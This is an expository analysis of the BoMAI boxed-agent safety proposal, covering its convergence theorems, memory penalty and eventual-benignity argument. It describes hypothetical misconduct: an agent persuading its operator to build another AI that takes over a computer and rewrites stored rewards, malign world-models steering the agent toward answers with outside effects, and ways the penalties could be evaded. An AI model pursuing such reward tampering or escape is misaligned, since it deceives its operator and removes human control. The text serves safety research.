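### From good predictions to human-level reward

Theorems 2 and 3 are about the accuracy of the MAP world-model. For a policy π, each of them has the form

$$\lim_{i\to\infty}\max_{\bar h_i}\left|P_\mu^{\pi}(\bar h_i\mid h_{<i})-P_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}^{\pi}(\bar h_i\mid h_{<i})\right|=0\quad\text{with probability 1,}$$

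where *h̄ᵢ* is any possible course of episode *i* and *h* with the subscript <*i* is the history before it. For every possible course of the episode, the probability given by the selected world-model gets arbitrarily close to the true one. Theorem 2 proves this for the mentor's policy πʰ, and Theorem 3 proves it for the agent's own plan π\*.

The proof of Theorem 2 shows that a bad forecast would bring the mentor back. Suppose that for some possible episode under the mentor, the selected world-model and the true environment give probabilities that differ by at least ε. At least one of them must then consider the episode reasonably likely. Both also keep a substantial weight in the agent's beliefs. Cohen and colleagues show that, with probability 1, the weight on the truth never falls below some positive number *z*, and the selected world-model's weight is at least as high as that of the true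 environment. So the agent itself gives this episode a probability of at least *zε*, and if the episode occurred, it would noticeably change the weight on one of the two world-models. Cohen and colleagues calculate that the expected information gain must therefore be at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,z^3\,\varepsilon\left(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

This keeps the exploration probability above a fixed positive level whenever there is an error of size ε. By Theorem 1, the exploration probability goes to zero, so such errors can happen only finitely many times. But the agent doesn't know *z*, so it can't work out how large its errors might be. A low exploration probability in a particular episode therefore doesn't prove that the forecasts are good.

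Theorem 3 relies on Hutter's earlier result that the forecasts of a MAP hypothesis converge to the truth on the sequence of events that actually occurs, provided the truth has positive prior weight. BoMAI's sequence comes from a mixture of the mentor's actions and its own. Once the exploration probability is below one half, the agent's own plan accounts for more than half of that mixture. A lasting error about the plan would then also be a lasting error about the mixture, and Hutter's result rules that out.

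These two results lead to Theorem 4 (Human-Level Intelligence):

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\left[V_\mu^{\pi^B}(h_{<i})-V_\mu^{\pi^h}(h_{<i})\right]\ge 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

πᴮ is BoMAI's complete behaviour, including the episodes it hands to the mentor. For any margin, however small, there are only finitely many episodes in which BoMAI's true expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin.

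Suppose the mentor's true expected reward in an episode is 7 out of 10, and the selected world-model's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth for both the mentor and the agent's plan. Its estimate for the mentor is then at least 6.9. The agent chose its plan because no other policy has a higher estimated reward in that world-model, so the estimate for the plan is also at least 6.9, and the plan's true expected reward is at least 6.8. The possible shortfall shrinks as the errors shrink. The difference between the plan and BoMAI's complete behaviour disappears as exploration fades.

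"Human-level" therefore has a narrow meaning. The benchmark is the reward this particular mentor would earn, so a poor mentor makes for a low benchmark. The reward also measures how well an answer satisfies the operator, whether or not it is correct. The theorem compares what BoMAI and the mentor would earn from the same point in the same history, so if BoMAI has annoyed the operator in earlier episodes, the mentor in the comparison faces an annoyed operator too. Cohen and colleagues use the term because the result holds for any task the operator chooses to reward.

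They expect BoMAI to do far better than this in practice. The agent draws every conclusion that its observations support, and they doubt that any human comes close. If the operator supplied enough relevant data about cancer, for example, BoMAI could learn to predict the effects of treatments and propose groundbreaking research, even if the mentor knew little about the subject. They call this speculation and say there is no clear result to aim for between human-level and optimal performance.

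One obstacle to proving that BoMAI becomes optimal is that Theorems 2 and 3 only cover what the mentor would do and what the agent plans to do. Suppose the worked example had a third answer that always earns 1, but the mentor never gives it and the selected world-model predicts a reward of 0 for it. The agent would never choose that answer, so no episode would correct the prediction, and the world-model could stay wrong about it forever without contradicting either theorem.

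## Why a perfect room is not enough

A sealed room makes outside power useless to BoMAI. But BoMAI plans with a learned world-model, and it is unambitious only if outside power is useless in that world-model too. Theorem 3 does not guarantee this, because it covers only the actions BoMAI takes, and BoMAI may never have tried to seize outside power.

### The memory-cell problem

The argument for the room depends on nobody changing an episode's rewards after the door opens, but Cohen and colleagues point out that these rewards are stored on a computer, where they can be changed.

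This allows two world-models. In the first, the entry model, the reward is the number the operator enters. In the second, the memory model, it is the number the computer's memory holds for that timestep a year later. If nobody has ever altered the memory, these numbers have always been the same, so both models have assigned the same probabilities to everything that has happened. Bayes' rule has therefore multiplied their weights by the same factors, and the ratio between the weights is still what it was in the prior, however long BoMAI has been running.

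The two world-models lead to different plans. Suppose an episode has ten timesteps and an honest answer would earn a total reward of 7. BoMAI could instead spend the episode persuading the operator that, once outside, she should build another AI that would take control of the computer and change all ten stored rewards to 1. She would find the persuasion tiresome and give rewards totaling 4. The entry model predicts 4 for this plan, so BoMAI gives the honest answer if it plans with that model. The memory model predicts nearly 10 if the scheme is likely to succeed within the year. An agent that plans with the memory model therefore has an outside incentive, even though the walls, the door and the protocol all work as designed.

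Michael Cohen said in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that it took him months to notice this kind of world-model. He and his colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee a well-behaved agent. The diagram describes the world, but the agent's incentives come from its world-model.

Altering a stored reward as a test would make the problem worse. BoMAI calculates its weights from the history in its memory, so the altered number would count as evidence for the memory model.

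Paul Christiano doubted that the design needed a special remedy. If BoMAI tried the scheme, the memory model would predict a total near 10, the operator would enter 4, and the memory model would lose weight. This could happen only finitely many times, so BoMAI would eventually stop trying. Cohen accepted this argument but wanted a result that did not depend on BoMAI behaving dangerously first. His approach is meant to correct the off-policy predictions without BoMAI ever testing them, which is a considerable advantage because a single test could be a successful takeover.

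### A machine with two phases

Cohen and colleagues remedy this with a prior that favours the entry model from the start, by penalising world-models for the memory they use during an episode. The entry model predicts what the operator will enter, so it only needs to keep track of the room. A model that predicts what the memory will hold in a year also has to keep track of the outside world, and it has to do so during the episode because it must output each reward before it reads the next action.

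They represent each world-model as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that has a finite set of internal states and reads and writes symbols on tapes divided into cells. Their version has five tapes:

- an action tape, from which the machine reads the agent's actions in order
- a noise tape of random bits, also read in order, which lets the machine make probabilistic predictions
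- an output tape, on which it writes observations and rewards
- a short work tape of ℓ cells, each of which holds one bit
- an unlimited work tape

The machine alternates between two phases, and each phase blocks one of the tapes:

| | During an episode | Between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Output tape | The machine can write observations and rewards | Blocked |
| Short work tape | Available | Available |
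| Unlimited work tape | The head cannot move | Available |

The machine can pause its simulation of the outside world during an episode. After *m* actions, it enters the phase between episodes and can use the unlimited tape to work out what happened outside while the door was shut, what the operator did after she left, and what state she is in when she returns. If the room is sealed, this delay loses no accuracy. The room can only be in finitely many states, so a finite number of cells is enough to simulate it. The class therefore contains the true environment, as the learning theorems require, provided that a computer with access to random bits could simulate the world.

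The memory model cannot postpone simulating the outside world in this way, because each reward it outputs depends on a year of outside events. It has to fit its simulation of those events into the ℓ cells of the short tape.

Every combination of a machine *k* and a limit ℓ is a separate world-model. Its prior weight is

$$w(\nu_k^{<\ell})\propto p_k\,\beta^{\ell},\qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

where *p*ₖ is a description weight that depends only on the machine. The designers choose β. Each extra cell multiplies the weight by β, so a smaller β is a harsher penalty.

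The 2020 paper does not specify *p*ₖ. In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues give a machine with *S* internal states a description weight proportional to 1/(*S*²*N*), where *N* is the number of machines with *S* states. They also count the states as memory, because doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding a cell, and a machine could otherwise use its states as extra memory without penalty. The space a world-model uses is therefore ℓ + log₂ *S*.

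### When the penalty is large enough

Suppose the memory model has a simpler description than the entry model, so that its description weight is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as large, but the memory model needs five more cells. The two models make identical predictions about everything that happens, so the odds in favour of the memory model stay at 2²⁰ × β⁵ forever.

If β is 0.01, the odds favor the entry model by roughly 9,500 to 1. If β is 0.5, they favor the memory model by 32,768 to 1. The odds are even when β is 0.0625. If the memory model needed only one extra cell, β would have to be less than about one in a million for the odds to favor the entry model. The designers know neither the difference in description weight nor the number of extra cells, so they cannot calculate a safe value of β in advance.

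### What makes a world-model benign

The entry model is benign and the memory model is not. Roughly, a world-model is benign if the rewards of an episode do not depend on outside events caused by that episode's actions. But a world-model's rewards are numbers on the output tape of an imaginary machine, and such numbers have no causes in the outside world. Cohen and colleagues connect the two with four definitions:

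1. A *real-world feature* F assigns a number between 0 and 1 to some or all of the possible states of the world.
2. F is *properly timed* if, whatever actions BoMAI takes, F has a value at least once between each action and the next. F₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ is its first value after action *j* of episode *i*.
3. A world-model *models* a properly timed feature F if, for every sequence of actions and every timestep, the reward it outputs has exactly the same probability distribution as F₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ would have in the real world after those actions.
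4. A world-model is *benign* if it models some feature F for which no cause of F₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ is an outside event that the actions of episode *i* helped to bring about.

If a world-model models F, maximising reward in that world-model is the same as maximising F in the real world. In the entry model, F is the number the operator enters. This number has outside causes, but they all come before the episode. In the memory model, F is the contents of a memory cell a year later, which the episode's actions can affect through the outside world.

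Cohen and colleagues leave open what the state of the world is, and say that making these definitions fully precise would be an enormous project. A more immediate problem is that they place no limit on what counts as a feature. One possible feature is "the reward that the memory model predicts, given all the texts BoMAI has produced so far". This feature depends only on the state of the room, because the computer in the room stores those texts and a random physical event in the room could settle any prediction that involves chance. The memory model models this feature perfectly and so counts as benign under a literal reading of the definition, even though BoMAI would still choose the text most likely to get the memory altered.

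The definition therefore needs to be restricted to natural features, such as the operator's entry or the contents of a memory cell. The draft discussed in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* seems to have had such a restriction. When a commenter suggested that there is always some feature arbitrarily close to the intended one, Cohen replied that there are only finitely many short English sentences. The published definition has no such restriction, so the safety theorem establishes very little.

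### Excluding world-models that use too much memory

Lemma 1 of the 2020 paper shows that a harsh enough penalty will probably exclude every world-model that uses more space than the truth:

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}\ \inf_{\pi}\ P_\mu^\pi\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \mathrm{Space}(\hat\nu^{(i)})\le\mathrm{Space}(\mu)\right]=1$$

Here μ can be any perfectly accurate world-model, and Space(μ) is the number of cells it has. By the lemma, the probability that BoMAI keeps returning to world-models that use more space than μ approaches zero as β does. Because of the infimum, this holds for every policy π. The result matters because β affects which world-models BoMAI selects, and therefore how it behaves.

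A world-model that uses more space than μ can be called heavy. There are infinitely many heavy world-models, and any of them could overtake μ through a run of lucky predictions. Cohen and colleagues deal with them all at once by pooling them into their weighted average, ρ. The prior weight of ρ is the total prior weight of all the heavy world-models. If a heavy world-model becomes the MAP world-model, its weight is at least as high as the weight of μ, so the pool's weight must be too. After a history *h*, this means that

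$$\frac{P_\rho^\pi(h)}{P_\mu^\pi(h)}\ \ge\ \frac{w(\mu)}{w(\rho)}.$$

The ratio on the left starts at 1, and its expected value never rises when the truth generates the data. By a standard inequality, the probability that the ratio ever reaches *c* is at most 1/*c*. The probability that a heavy world-model is ever selected is therefore at most *w*(ρ)/*w*(μ).

The prior makes it possible to calculate this bound. Let *p* be the description weight of μ, let *L* be the number of cells it has, and scale the description weights so that they sum to 1. The prior weight of μ is then proportional to *p*β^*L*. Each machine *k* contributes *p*ₖ(β^(*L*+1) + β^(*L*+2) + …) to the pool, and these contributions add up to β^(*L*+1)/(1 − β). Dividing the second weight by the first gives

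$$P[\text{failure}]\ \le\ \frac{\beta^{L+1}/(1-\beta)}{p\,\beta^{L}}\ =\ \frac{\beta}{p\,(1-\beta)}.$$

*L* cancels, so the bound doesn't depend on how much memory it takes to simulate the room. The bound does depend heavily on *p*. If *p* is 2⁻¹⁰, a β of 0.00001 limits the probability of failure to about 1 per cent. If *p* is 2⁻²⁰, β has to be about a thousand times smaller for the same result. Once β reaches *p*/(1 + *p*), the bound is at least 1, so it no longer limits the probability of failure.

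The inequality behind the bound can hold with equality. Suppose there is only one heavy world-model, ρ, and its prior weight is 1/1,024 that of μ. It predicts that ten fair coin flips will all come up heads, and otherwise agrees with μ. With probability 1/1,024 it is right, and its posterior weight then equals that of μ forever. Otherwise it is eliminated. The upper bound on the probability of failure, *w*(ρ)/*w*(μ), is also 1/1,024.

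The simple formula for β applies to the 2020 paper's prior. In the 2021 version, a world-model can use as little as a fraction of a cell more space than the true one, because a machine with 1,001 states uses only slightly more space than one with 1,000. The probability of failure still goes to zero as β does, but it can do so much more slowly.

### The Space Requirements Assumption and Theorem 5

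The lemma rules out heavy world-models, but the safety claim is about non-benign ones. Cohen and colleagues connect the two with the Space Requirements Assumption: if ε is small enough, with probability 1, any non-benign world-model that is ε-accurate on-policy after some episode uses more space than μ.

A world-model is "ε-accurate on-policy" if, given the history so far and BoMAI's policy, the probability it assigns to any event in the rest of BoMAI's life is within ε of the true probability. This condition is demanding, which makes the assumption weaker, since it only has to hold for world-models that meet the condition. The assumption rests on the idea that such a world-model has to simulate the room in detail, and a non-benign one also has to simulate some of the outside world.

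Theorem 5 (Eventual Benignity) follows:

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}P_\mu^{\pi^B}\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\right]=1$$

The proof combines three facts and derives a contradiction:

1. With probability 1, the MAP world-model is ε-accurate on-policy from some episode onwards. This is Hutter's result about MAP predictions, which the proof of Theorem 3 also uses.
2. With probability 1, every non-benign world-model that is this accurate uses more space than μ. This is the Space Requirements Assumption.
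3. With a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches zero, the MAP world-model uses no more space than μ from some episode onwards. This is Lemma 1.
4. Suppose all three hold, but the MAP world-model is non-benign infinitely often. Then it is non-benign in some episode late enough for the first and third facts to apply. It is accurate in that episode, so it uses more space than μ. But by the third fact it doesn't.

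So whenever the three facts hold, the MAP world-model is non-benign only finitely often. With the 2020 prior, the probability that BoMAI eventually becomes and remains unambitious is therefore at least 1 − β/(*p*(1 − β)). For any given β this bound can be less than 1, and the theorem does not give the number of episodes this takes.

The proof is short because most of the result comes from the assumption, which has to hold for every accurate non-benign world-model, however clever its design. For example, the prior doesn't penalise computation time, so a non-benign world-model could save memory by recalculating the state of the outside world whenever it needs it. The one-way tapes make this difficult, since the machine cannot reread old actions or random bits, but nobody has proved that such a model always needs extra memory cells.

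The assumption is easiest to satisfy if μ is the perfectly accurate world-model that uses the least space. But a program that uses as few cells as possible may be very complicated, which would give it a low description weight and require an even smaller β.

### The earlier design: a time penalty and an amnesia drug

The first versions of BoMAI, from 2019, penalised time instead of memory. In the May 2019 version, a world-model whose Turing machine could take ℓ computation steps per episode had a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ. This was meant to make the memory model lose because it was slow.

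To predict what the memory will hold in a year, the memory model has to simulate that year, including actions BoMAI has not yet taken. The model has to predict those actions too, and when a prediction is wrong, it has to rewind and redo the simulation, which takes extra time. To ensure that some predictions would be wrong, Cohen and colleagues added a random event at the end of every episode. The operator enters an antechamber, where with a fixed probability she has to take a drug that erases her memory of what just happened.

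Cohen and colleagues needed a random event with consequences, because a cleverer memory model could handle an inconsequential one separately and avoid the rewinding. Amnesia was a good candidate because a world-model in which it makes no difference presumably leaves out how information gets out of the room with the operator, which would make that world-model benign. They hoped later research would make the amnesia drug unnecessary.

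The early discussion also exposed a flaw in the prior. In the first draft, a machine's weight depended on the length of the shortest program that could print its description, however long that program ran. Christiano pointed out that the program could calculate the predictions for the first *N* episodes in advance and store them in the machine as a lookup table. By his estimate, the time penalty would have no effect until *N* exceeded BB(10¹²), a value of the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. Cohen responded by basing the weight on the machine's number of states.

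The paper presented at AAAI in 2020 replaced the time penalty with the space penalty. This removed the need for the drug and for two assumptions, Useless Computation and No Grue. The safety argument depended on the Space Requirements Assumption instead.

### An operator who thinks about the outside world

Some objections to the time-based version also apply to the new one. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter named Joe pointed out that simulating what the operator does after she leaves could help a world-model to model her mind, and so predict her rewards. If a benign world-model did this too, the memory model would not need to be slower than the benign one.

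David Krueger made a related point. When the operator decides on a reward, she thinks about what will happen after the episode, so a world-model that predicts her has to account for those later events. It could simulate her brain in detail, including her thoughts about the future. But if approximate predictions are good enough, simulating the outside world may take less computation than simulating her idea of it.

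Suppose the operator is an engineer who asks BoMAI for a bridge design. She rewards designs she thinks will stand up. One world-model simulates her judgement, and another simulates the bridge after she has built it. If she is a good engineer, the two predict nearly the same rewards. But in the second model, the reward depends on what happens to the bridge, so BoMAI would gain from persuading her to have someone prop up the bridge.

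Cohen replied to Joe that some of the outside simulation might be useful, but his argument only required that it not be perfectly useful, so that a shorter computation could always achieve the same thing. He told Krueger that a clever memory model could reuse part of its simulation of the operator's thoughts when simulating the real future. But he did not expect the operator to imagine everything about the future that an accurate world-model would need, so some extra work would remain. He wanted to derive the assumption from a more basic principle, that the quickest way to simulate one course of events never includes simulating another that rules it out, but he couldn't find a way to formalise it.

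With the space penalty, Cohen's reply is convincing for very accurate world-models. The real operator sometimes misjudges a bridge, changes her mind or makes a typing error, and a world-model that is ε-accurate for a tiny ε has to predict all of this. It therefore needs a detailed simulation of her brain, and simulating the real bridge as well takes extra memory. Krueger's objection is stronger for rough world-models, because a crude simulation of a bridge could easily take less memory than a simulation of an engineer's brain. The Space Requirements Assumption does not cover rough world-models, and BoMAI may use them for a long time before it has an accurate one.

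### Evidence from ten simulated tasks

Cohen and colleagues also looked for empirical support by testing a simpler claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used data from the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for reinforcement learners. For each task, they considered the agents that scored above the median and used a neural network, and selected the one whose widest hidden layer had the fewest units. They used the width of that layer as a proxy for memory, and the number of variables that describe the task's state as a proxy for the size of the environment. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels.

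| Task | State variables | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Network width tends to increase with environment size, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. But the two BipedalWalker tasks have the same number of state variables and differ fourfold in network width, so something other than size, perhaps difficulty, also matters.

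The data provide little evidence about the Space Requirements Assumption. Programmers chose the widths, often as round numbers, and nobody showed that a narrower network would have failed. At least five of the ten agents use methods such as Q-learning, which learn how good actions are without learning to predict the environment, so their networks are not world-models. Most importantly, the assumption is about the least memory that any accurate non-benign world-model could use, and examples of programs that use a lot of memory cannot show that no smaller such model exists.

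Cohen and colleagues present the results mainly to show that the assumption can be tested, and do not claim to have settled whether it is true. They suggest comparing pairs of environments in which one contains the other, as the world contains the room. They found no existing data on such pairs.

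## What the guarantee leaves open before the limit

Theorem 5 covers only the long run. BoMAI would still satisfy it if it planned with non-benign world-models for its first ten million episodes and with benign ones ever after. At one episode a day, that dangerous period would last about 27,000 years. Michael Cohen suspects that BoMAI is unambitious for its whole life, but he explains in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that the title says "asymptotically" because he has proved only that BoMAI is unambitious in the limit.

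### No date and no second chance

The theorem gives no way to calculate when the dangerous period ends. A world-model can match the true one for *N* episodes and then depart from it, and BoMAI cannot distinguish the two from what it observes in those episodes. If such a world-model starts with more weight than the true one, it keeps the greater weight at least until episode *N*. The prior does not penalise the memory used to count episodes, because the machine can keep count on its unlimited tape. *N* can be enormous even when the program is short, since the largest number that a program of a given length can produce grows faster than any computable function of that length. So no computable formula based on program length can give an episode by which every such world-model will have failed.

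Cohen considered letting the mentor choose every action until the danger had passed. World-models that need too many computing resources can drop out while the mentor is in charge. But the leading world-model cannot become accurate about BoMAI's plans then, because only BoMAI's own episodes test those predictions. Extending the mentor's control just delays that learning. Cohen argued that BoMAI would then be dangerous only while it was also confused, like a self-driving car. He could not think of a plausible and dangerous world-model for this period, though he put little weight on his failure to find one.

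The proof also assumes that the episodes continue on an intact computer. If BoMAI talks the operator into a successful takeover in episode 40, the non-benign world-model may well lose weight later, but too late to undo the takeover. Paul Christiano said that asymptotic safety is easier to achieve than Cohen made it sound, given the implicit assumption that "nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time". Wei Dai asked whether the draft stated this assumption, and Cohen agreed that it did not. Dai also asked for a concrete bound on how long BoMAI takes to become benign, but added that a bound might be of only academic interest if a single bad episode could lead to disaster.

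### An early lesson about the door

Cohen and colleagues defend the early period informally. BoMAI should quickly learn that an early exit ends its rewards for the episode, and the mentor can reinforce this by ending some exploratory episodes early. BoMAI should take much longer to model the outside world in enough detail for elaborate plans, because it never observes that world directly. By the time it could make dangerous plans, it would already have learned that they bring no reward. Cohen and colleagues also think that eventual unambitiousness with high probability does not happen by accident, and that everything is probably pushing BoMAI in that direction throughout its life. They expect some readers to dismiss this as hand-waving.

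The lesson about the door rules out a crude world-model in which rewards keep arriving after the operator leaves, but it doesn't rule out the memory model. The zeros that the computer stores after an early exit are still in its memory a year later, so the memory model predicts them as well as the entry model does.

Christiano worried more generally that an algorithm's behaviour in the limit is a poor guide to its behaviour at any realistic time if the algorithm becomes safe only because it eventually uses an impractical amount of computation. Cohen agreed with the principle but did not think that BoMAI's safety depended on eventually using that much computation.

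### The price of a small β

The memory penalty β has to be small to make eventual safety likely, but a small β also delays it. The probability of failure is at most β/(*p*(1 − β)), where *p* is the description weight of the true world-model. Suppose *p* is 2⁻⁹⁹⁰, which corresponds to a description about 990 bits long, or 124 characters of ordinary computer text. That is very short for a program that includes the whole world. If the designers accept a failure probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, β has to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

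Each extra memory cell then divides a world-model's prior weight by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. To make up for this, the world-model has to give the observed history 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the probability that its rival gives it, an advantage of 1,000 bits. A model of the room that uses a million cells needs an advantage of about a billion bits to overtake an equally simple world-model that uses none.

If the better model gains one bit for every character the operator types, and she types five characters a second, she would have to type without a break for more than six years. A million cells is a very low estimate for a room that contains a person. With just one cell for each of the roughly 86 billion neurons in her brain, the typing would take more than 500,000 years.

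BoMAI would spend this time planning with rough world-models, which the Space Requirements Assumption does not cover. A smaller β therefore makes permanent failure less likely but lengthens the period in which the theorem offers no protection.

Dai noticed that the penalty in the 2019 design had a similar effect. It was fixed for each world-model, while evidence accumulated with every episode, so BoMAI would move towards the most accurate world-model whatever the value of β. He concluded that a small β might delay the dangerous stage without removing it. Cohen replied that the penalty only has to outweigh any advantage in simplicity that a malign world-model has over an equally accurate benign one, not accuracy itself. He also pointed out that a single β works for infinitely many world-models at once, so a longer wait does not give malign ones more chances to be selected. Both replies hold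 for the memory penalty, but they only cover behaviour in the limit.

If β is extremely small, BoMAI at first treats its observations as coin flips, which makes it useless but harmless. Cohen suggested starting with such a value and increasing it. Dai asked how the designers would know when to stop, since they could not safely find the limit by trial and error. He also doubted that any value would make BoMAI both safe and clever enough to explain how to build a safe AI that needs no box.

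Cohen then suggested keeping β at a safe value but excluding world-models that use less than some minimum amount of computation, and raising this minimum until BoMAI performs at human level. With the current prior, the minimum would be a number of memory cells. BoMAI would no longer need a billion bits of evidence before it used a detailed model of the room. But if the minimum reached the number of cells that a non-benign world-model uses, the prior would no longer penalize that model for its extra cells, so the designers would still need to know when to stop raising the minimum.

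### World-models that contain a reasoner

BoMAI learns the lesson about the door first only if it builds its picture of the outside world slowly. Dai argued that some world-models may contain an intelligent reasoner from the start. A short program could simulate a simple universe in which life evolves. The inhabitants might work out that someone is using their universe to make predictions, and learn to control those predictions. They could predict the operator accurately for many episodes, so that their world-model gains weight, and then use their influence over BoMAI to affect our world. Writers on the subject call such a world-model malign.

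A malign world-model could beat a more direct one because a short program can contain a reasoner that finds complicated solutions for itself. Dai compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. A list of every step the robot must take to reach another star would be very long. The shortest program that gets it there is probably a general intelligence with some goal that requires the journey. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts a human operator well might be a reasoner with some motive to predict her.

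Another commenter described how such a reasoner could mislead BoMAI without making any false prediction that BoMAI would test. Suppose the mentor's best answer earns 6 and BoMAI could give two better ones. Answer A earns 9. Answer B earns 7 and has an effect outside the room that the reasoner wants. The malign world-model predicts 6 for the mentor's answer, 7 for B and 0 for A. BoMAI gives answer B and earns 7, as predicted. This can go on forever without contradicting the learning theorems, because BoMAI never tries A.

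Cohen replied that if the reasoner chooses which answers to promote based on their outside effects, the predicted rewards depend on outside events, so the world-model is non-benign and his assumption about computation excludes it. If the reasoner chooses them in some other way, he argued, the world-model is benign.

Under the memory penalty, the first half of this reply is weaker than it looks. Between episodes, when memory is free, the reasoner could work out which answers it prefers, then keep only a short list of them during the episode. The list takes up some cells, so this world-model uses more memory than the same one without the list, but far less than one that simulates the outside world during the episode. A small enough β would still penalise the world-model with the list heavily.

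### From a time penalty to a memory penalty

Cohen, Dai and Christiano debated whether a penalty on computation time would keep malign world-models out. Cohen and colleagues have since replaced the time penalty with the memory penalty, so some of the arguments no longer apply.

Dai's first concern was quantum physics. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs exponential time to simulate a general quantum system. A time penalty would therefore give an accurate physical model almost no weight, and a reasoner that found good shortcuts could beat an agent that used the penalty. This matters much less with a memory penalty, because an ordinary computer can add up the contributions of a quantum system's possible histories one at a time and reuse the same memory for each. This takes an immense amount of time but only moderate memory.

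Cohen replied mainly that simulating aliens is slow. If they have a good method for predicting the operator, a world-model that uses the method directly will be faster than one that simulates the aliens using it. He was 75 per cent confident that evolving life inside a world-model would slow it down severely. Dai answered that the direct world-model might have a much longer description, because it has to spell out a method that the aliens can discover. Christiano added that the aliens might be able to run their method at full speed, for example by exploiting a bug in the program that simulates their universe. He thought that slowness probably ruled out whole civilisations, but not simpler scientists.

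Cohen's reply no longer works in its original form under the memory penalty, because that penalty doesn't count computation time. A machine can simulate billions of years of evolution between episodes without being penalised. But the unlimited tape is frozen during an episode, so the aliens would have to copy their method onto the short tape. If the method takes up 10,000 bits and β is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the resulting penalty is equivalent to ten million bits of evidence. A direct world-model can build the same method into its machine's rules, which adds roughly 10,000 bits to its description and needs no extra cells. On this point, the memory penalty seems to be a better defence than the time penalty was.

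The guarantee is less reassuring for the long period in which BoMAI can use only a few cells. During that time, a world-model gains an advantage by working out between episodes what the operator is likely to do and storing a very short summary. A good reasoner could do this, but so could a forecasting method without goals. Cohen expected the goal-free method to have the shorter description, because a malign program needs everything a good forecaster needs plus instructions for betraying BoMAI. Christiano thought the shortest good forecaster might already be a reasoner with its own goals. Neither had a proof, and changing the penalty does not settle the question.

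With either penalty, the MAP rule gives BoMAI some protection, because BoMAI follows only the world-model with the highest weight and malign world-models cannot combine their influence. Cohen thought that if an agent averaged over world-models instead, malign ones with a fiftieth of the total weight might be enough for a takeover. Christiano was not convinced that the rule helped much, since he thought the most probable world-model might well be malign.

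Christiano's lookup-table objection to the first 2019 prior may still apply. He assumed that an accurate physical simulation takes at least 10¹⁵ steps per episode and that β is less than 0.999, which penalizes the simulation by more than 10¹² bits. A table for the first *N* episodes avoids this penalty and needs only a few bits plus the description of *N*, so the penalty begins to matter only when describing *N* takes about 10¹² bits. Cohen estimated a one-in-five chance that malign reasoners would dominate this prior at some finite time, and conceded that this was far too high.

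The same trick could defeat a memory penalty if a machine stored the table in its internal states, where it would take up no cells. The 2020 paper does not rule this out, because it does not specify the description weight, but the 2021 prior rules it out by penalising machines with many states.

### Safety over a whole lifetime

In a follow-up post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (2019), Cohen asked whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit. He imagined an agent that correctly learns what people want from the evidence it receives. Some sequence of observations would convince even this agent that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays have a tiny but positive probability of flipping exactly the bits in its memory that produce such a sequence, so nobody can guarantee its safety with probability 1.

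This shows that we can't expect certainty, but a 99.9 per cent guarantee over a whole lifetime would still be valuable. One commenter suggested trying to bound the probability that an agent is performing badly by a given time. Another described delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent hands a decision to a human adviser unless it is confident that the adviser might take the same action. This approach bounds regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. The bound requires an adviser who never makes an irreversible mistake and has some chance of choosing the best action. It also requires an environment with finitely many states, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

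Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a lifetime bound without restricting the environment to finitely many states. Their agent takes its world-models in descending order of weight until they cover more than a fraction *b* of its total belief. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. The agent hands decisions to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy's lowest expected reward is zero.

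The bound applies to any event *E* that has never happened before, as long as a program with limited resources could recognise it from the history and the agent's next action. The designers don't need to know how to describe it. The probability that the agent's own action never causes *E* for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-b}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here *w*(μ) is the prior weight of the true world-model, and *c*_E is the ratio of a doom model's prior weight to *w*(μ). The doom model is identical to the true model until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

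Until *E* happens, the doom model makes the same predictions as the truth, so no evidence can reduce its weight relative to the truth. If *b* is high enough, the agent probably always includes the doom model among the world-models it considers. Any action that causes *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers another action or calls the mentor. The doom model protects the pessimistic agent because ordinary experience never contradicts it, and the memory model puts BoMAI at risk for the same reason.

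This protection also requires the agent to take almost all of its belief into account. If *w*(μ) is 2⁻⁹⁹⁰, *c*_E is 2⁻²⁰ and the acceptable failure probability is 2⁻¹⁰, the agent can ignore only 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of its total belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first and using the resulting weights as a new prior. If this raised *w*(μ) to one half, the agent could ignore 2⁻³¹ of its belief, or about one part in two billion.

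As long as the mentor does not cause the disaster, the bound protects people starting with the agent's first action, without a sealed room or short episodes. But it gives no date by which the agent becomes useful. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent matches the mentor's performance only in the limit, and the only finite performance bounds they know of for general environments are for predicting the results of the agent's own actions. In such environments, an agent can fall into a trap before it can learn that the trap exists.

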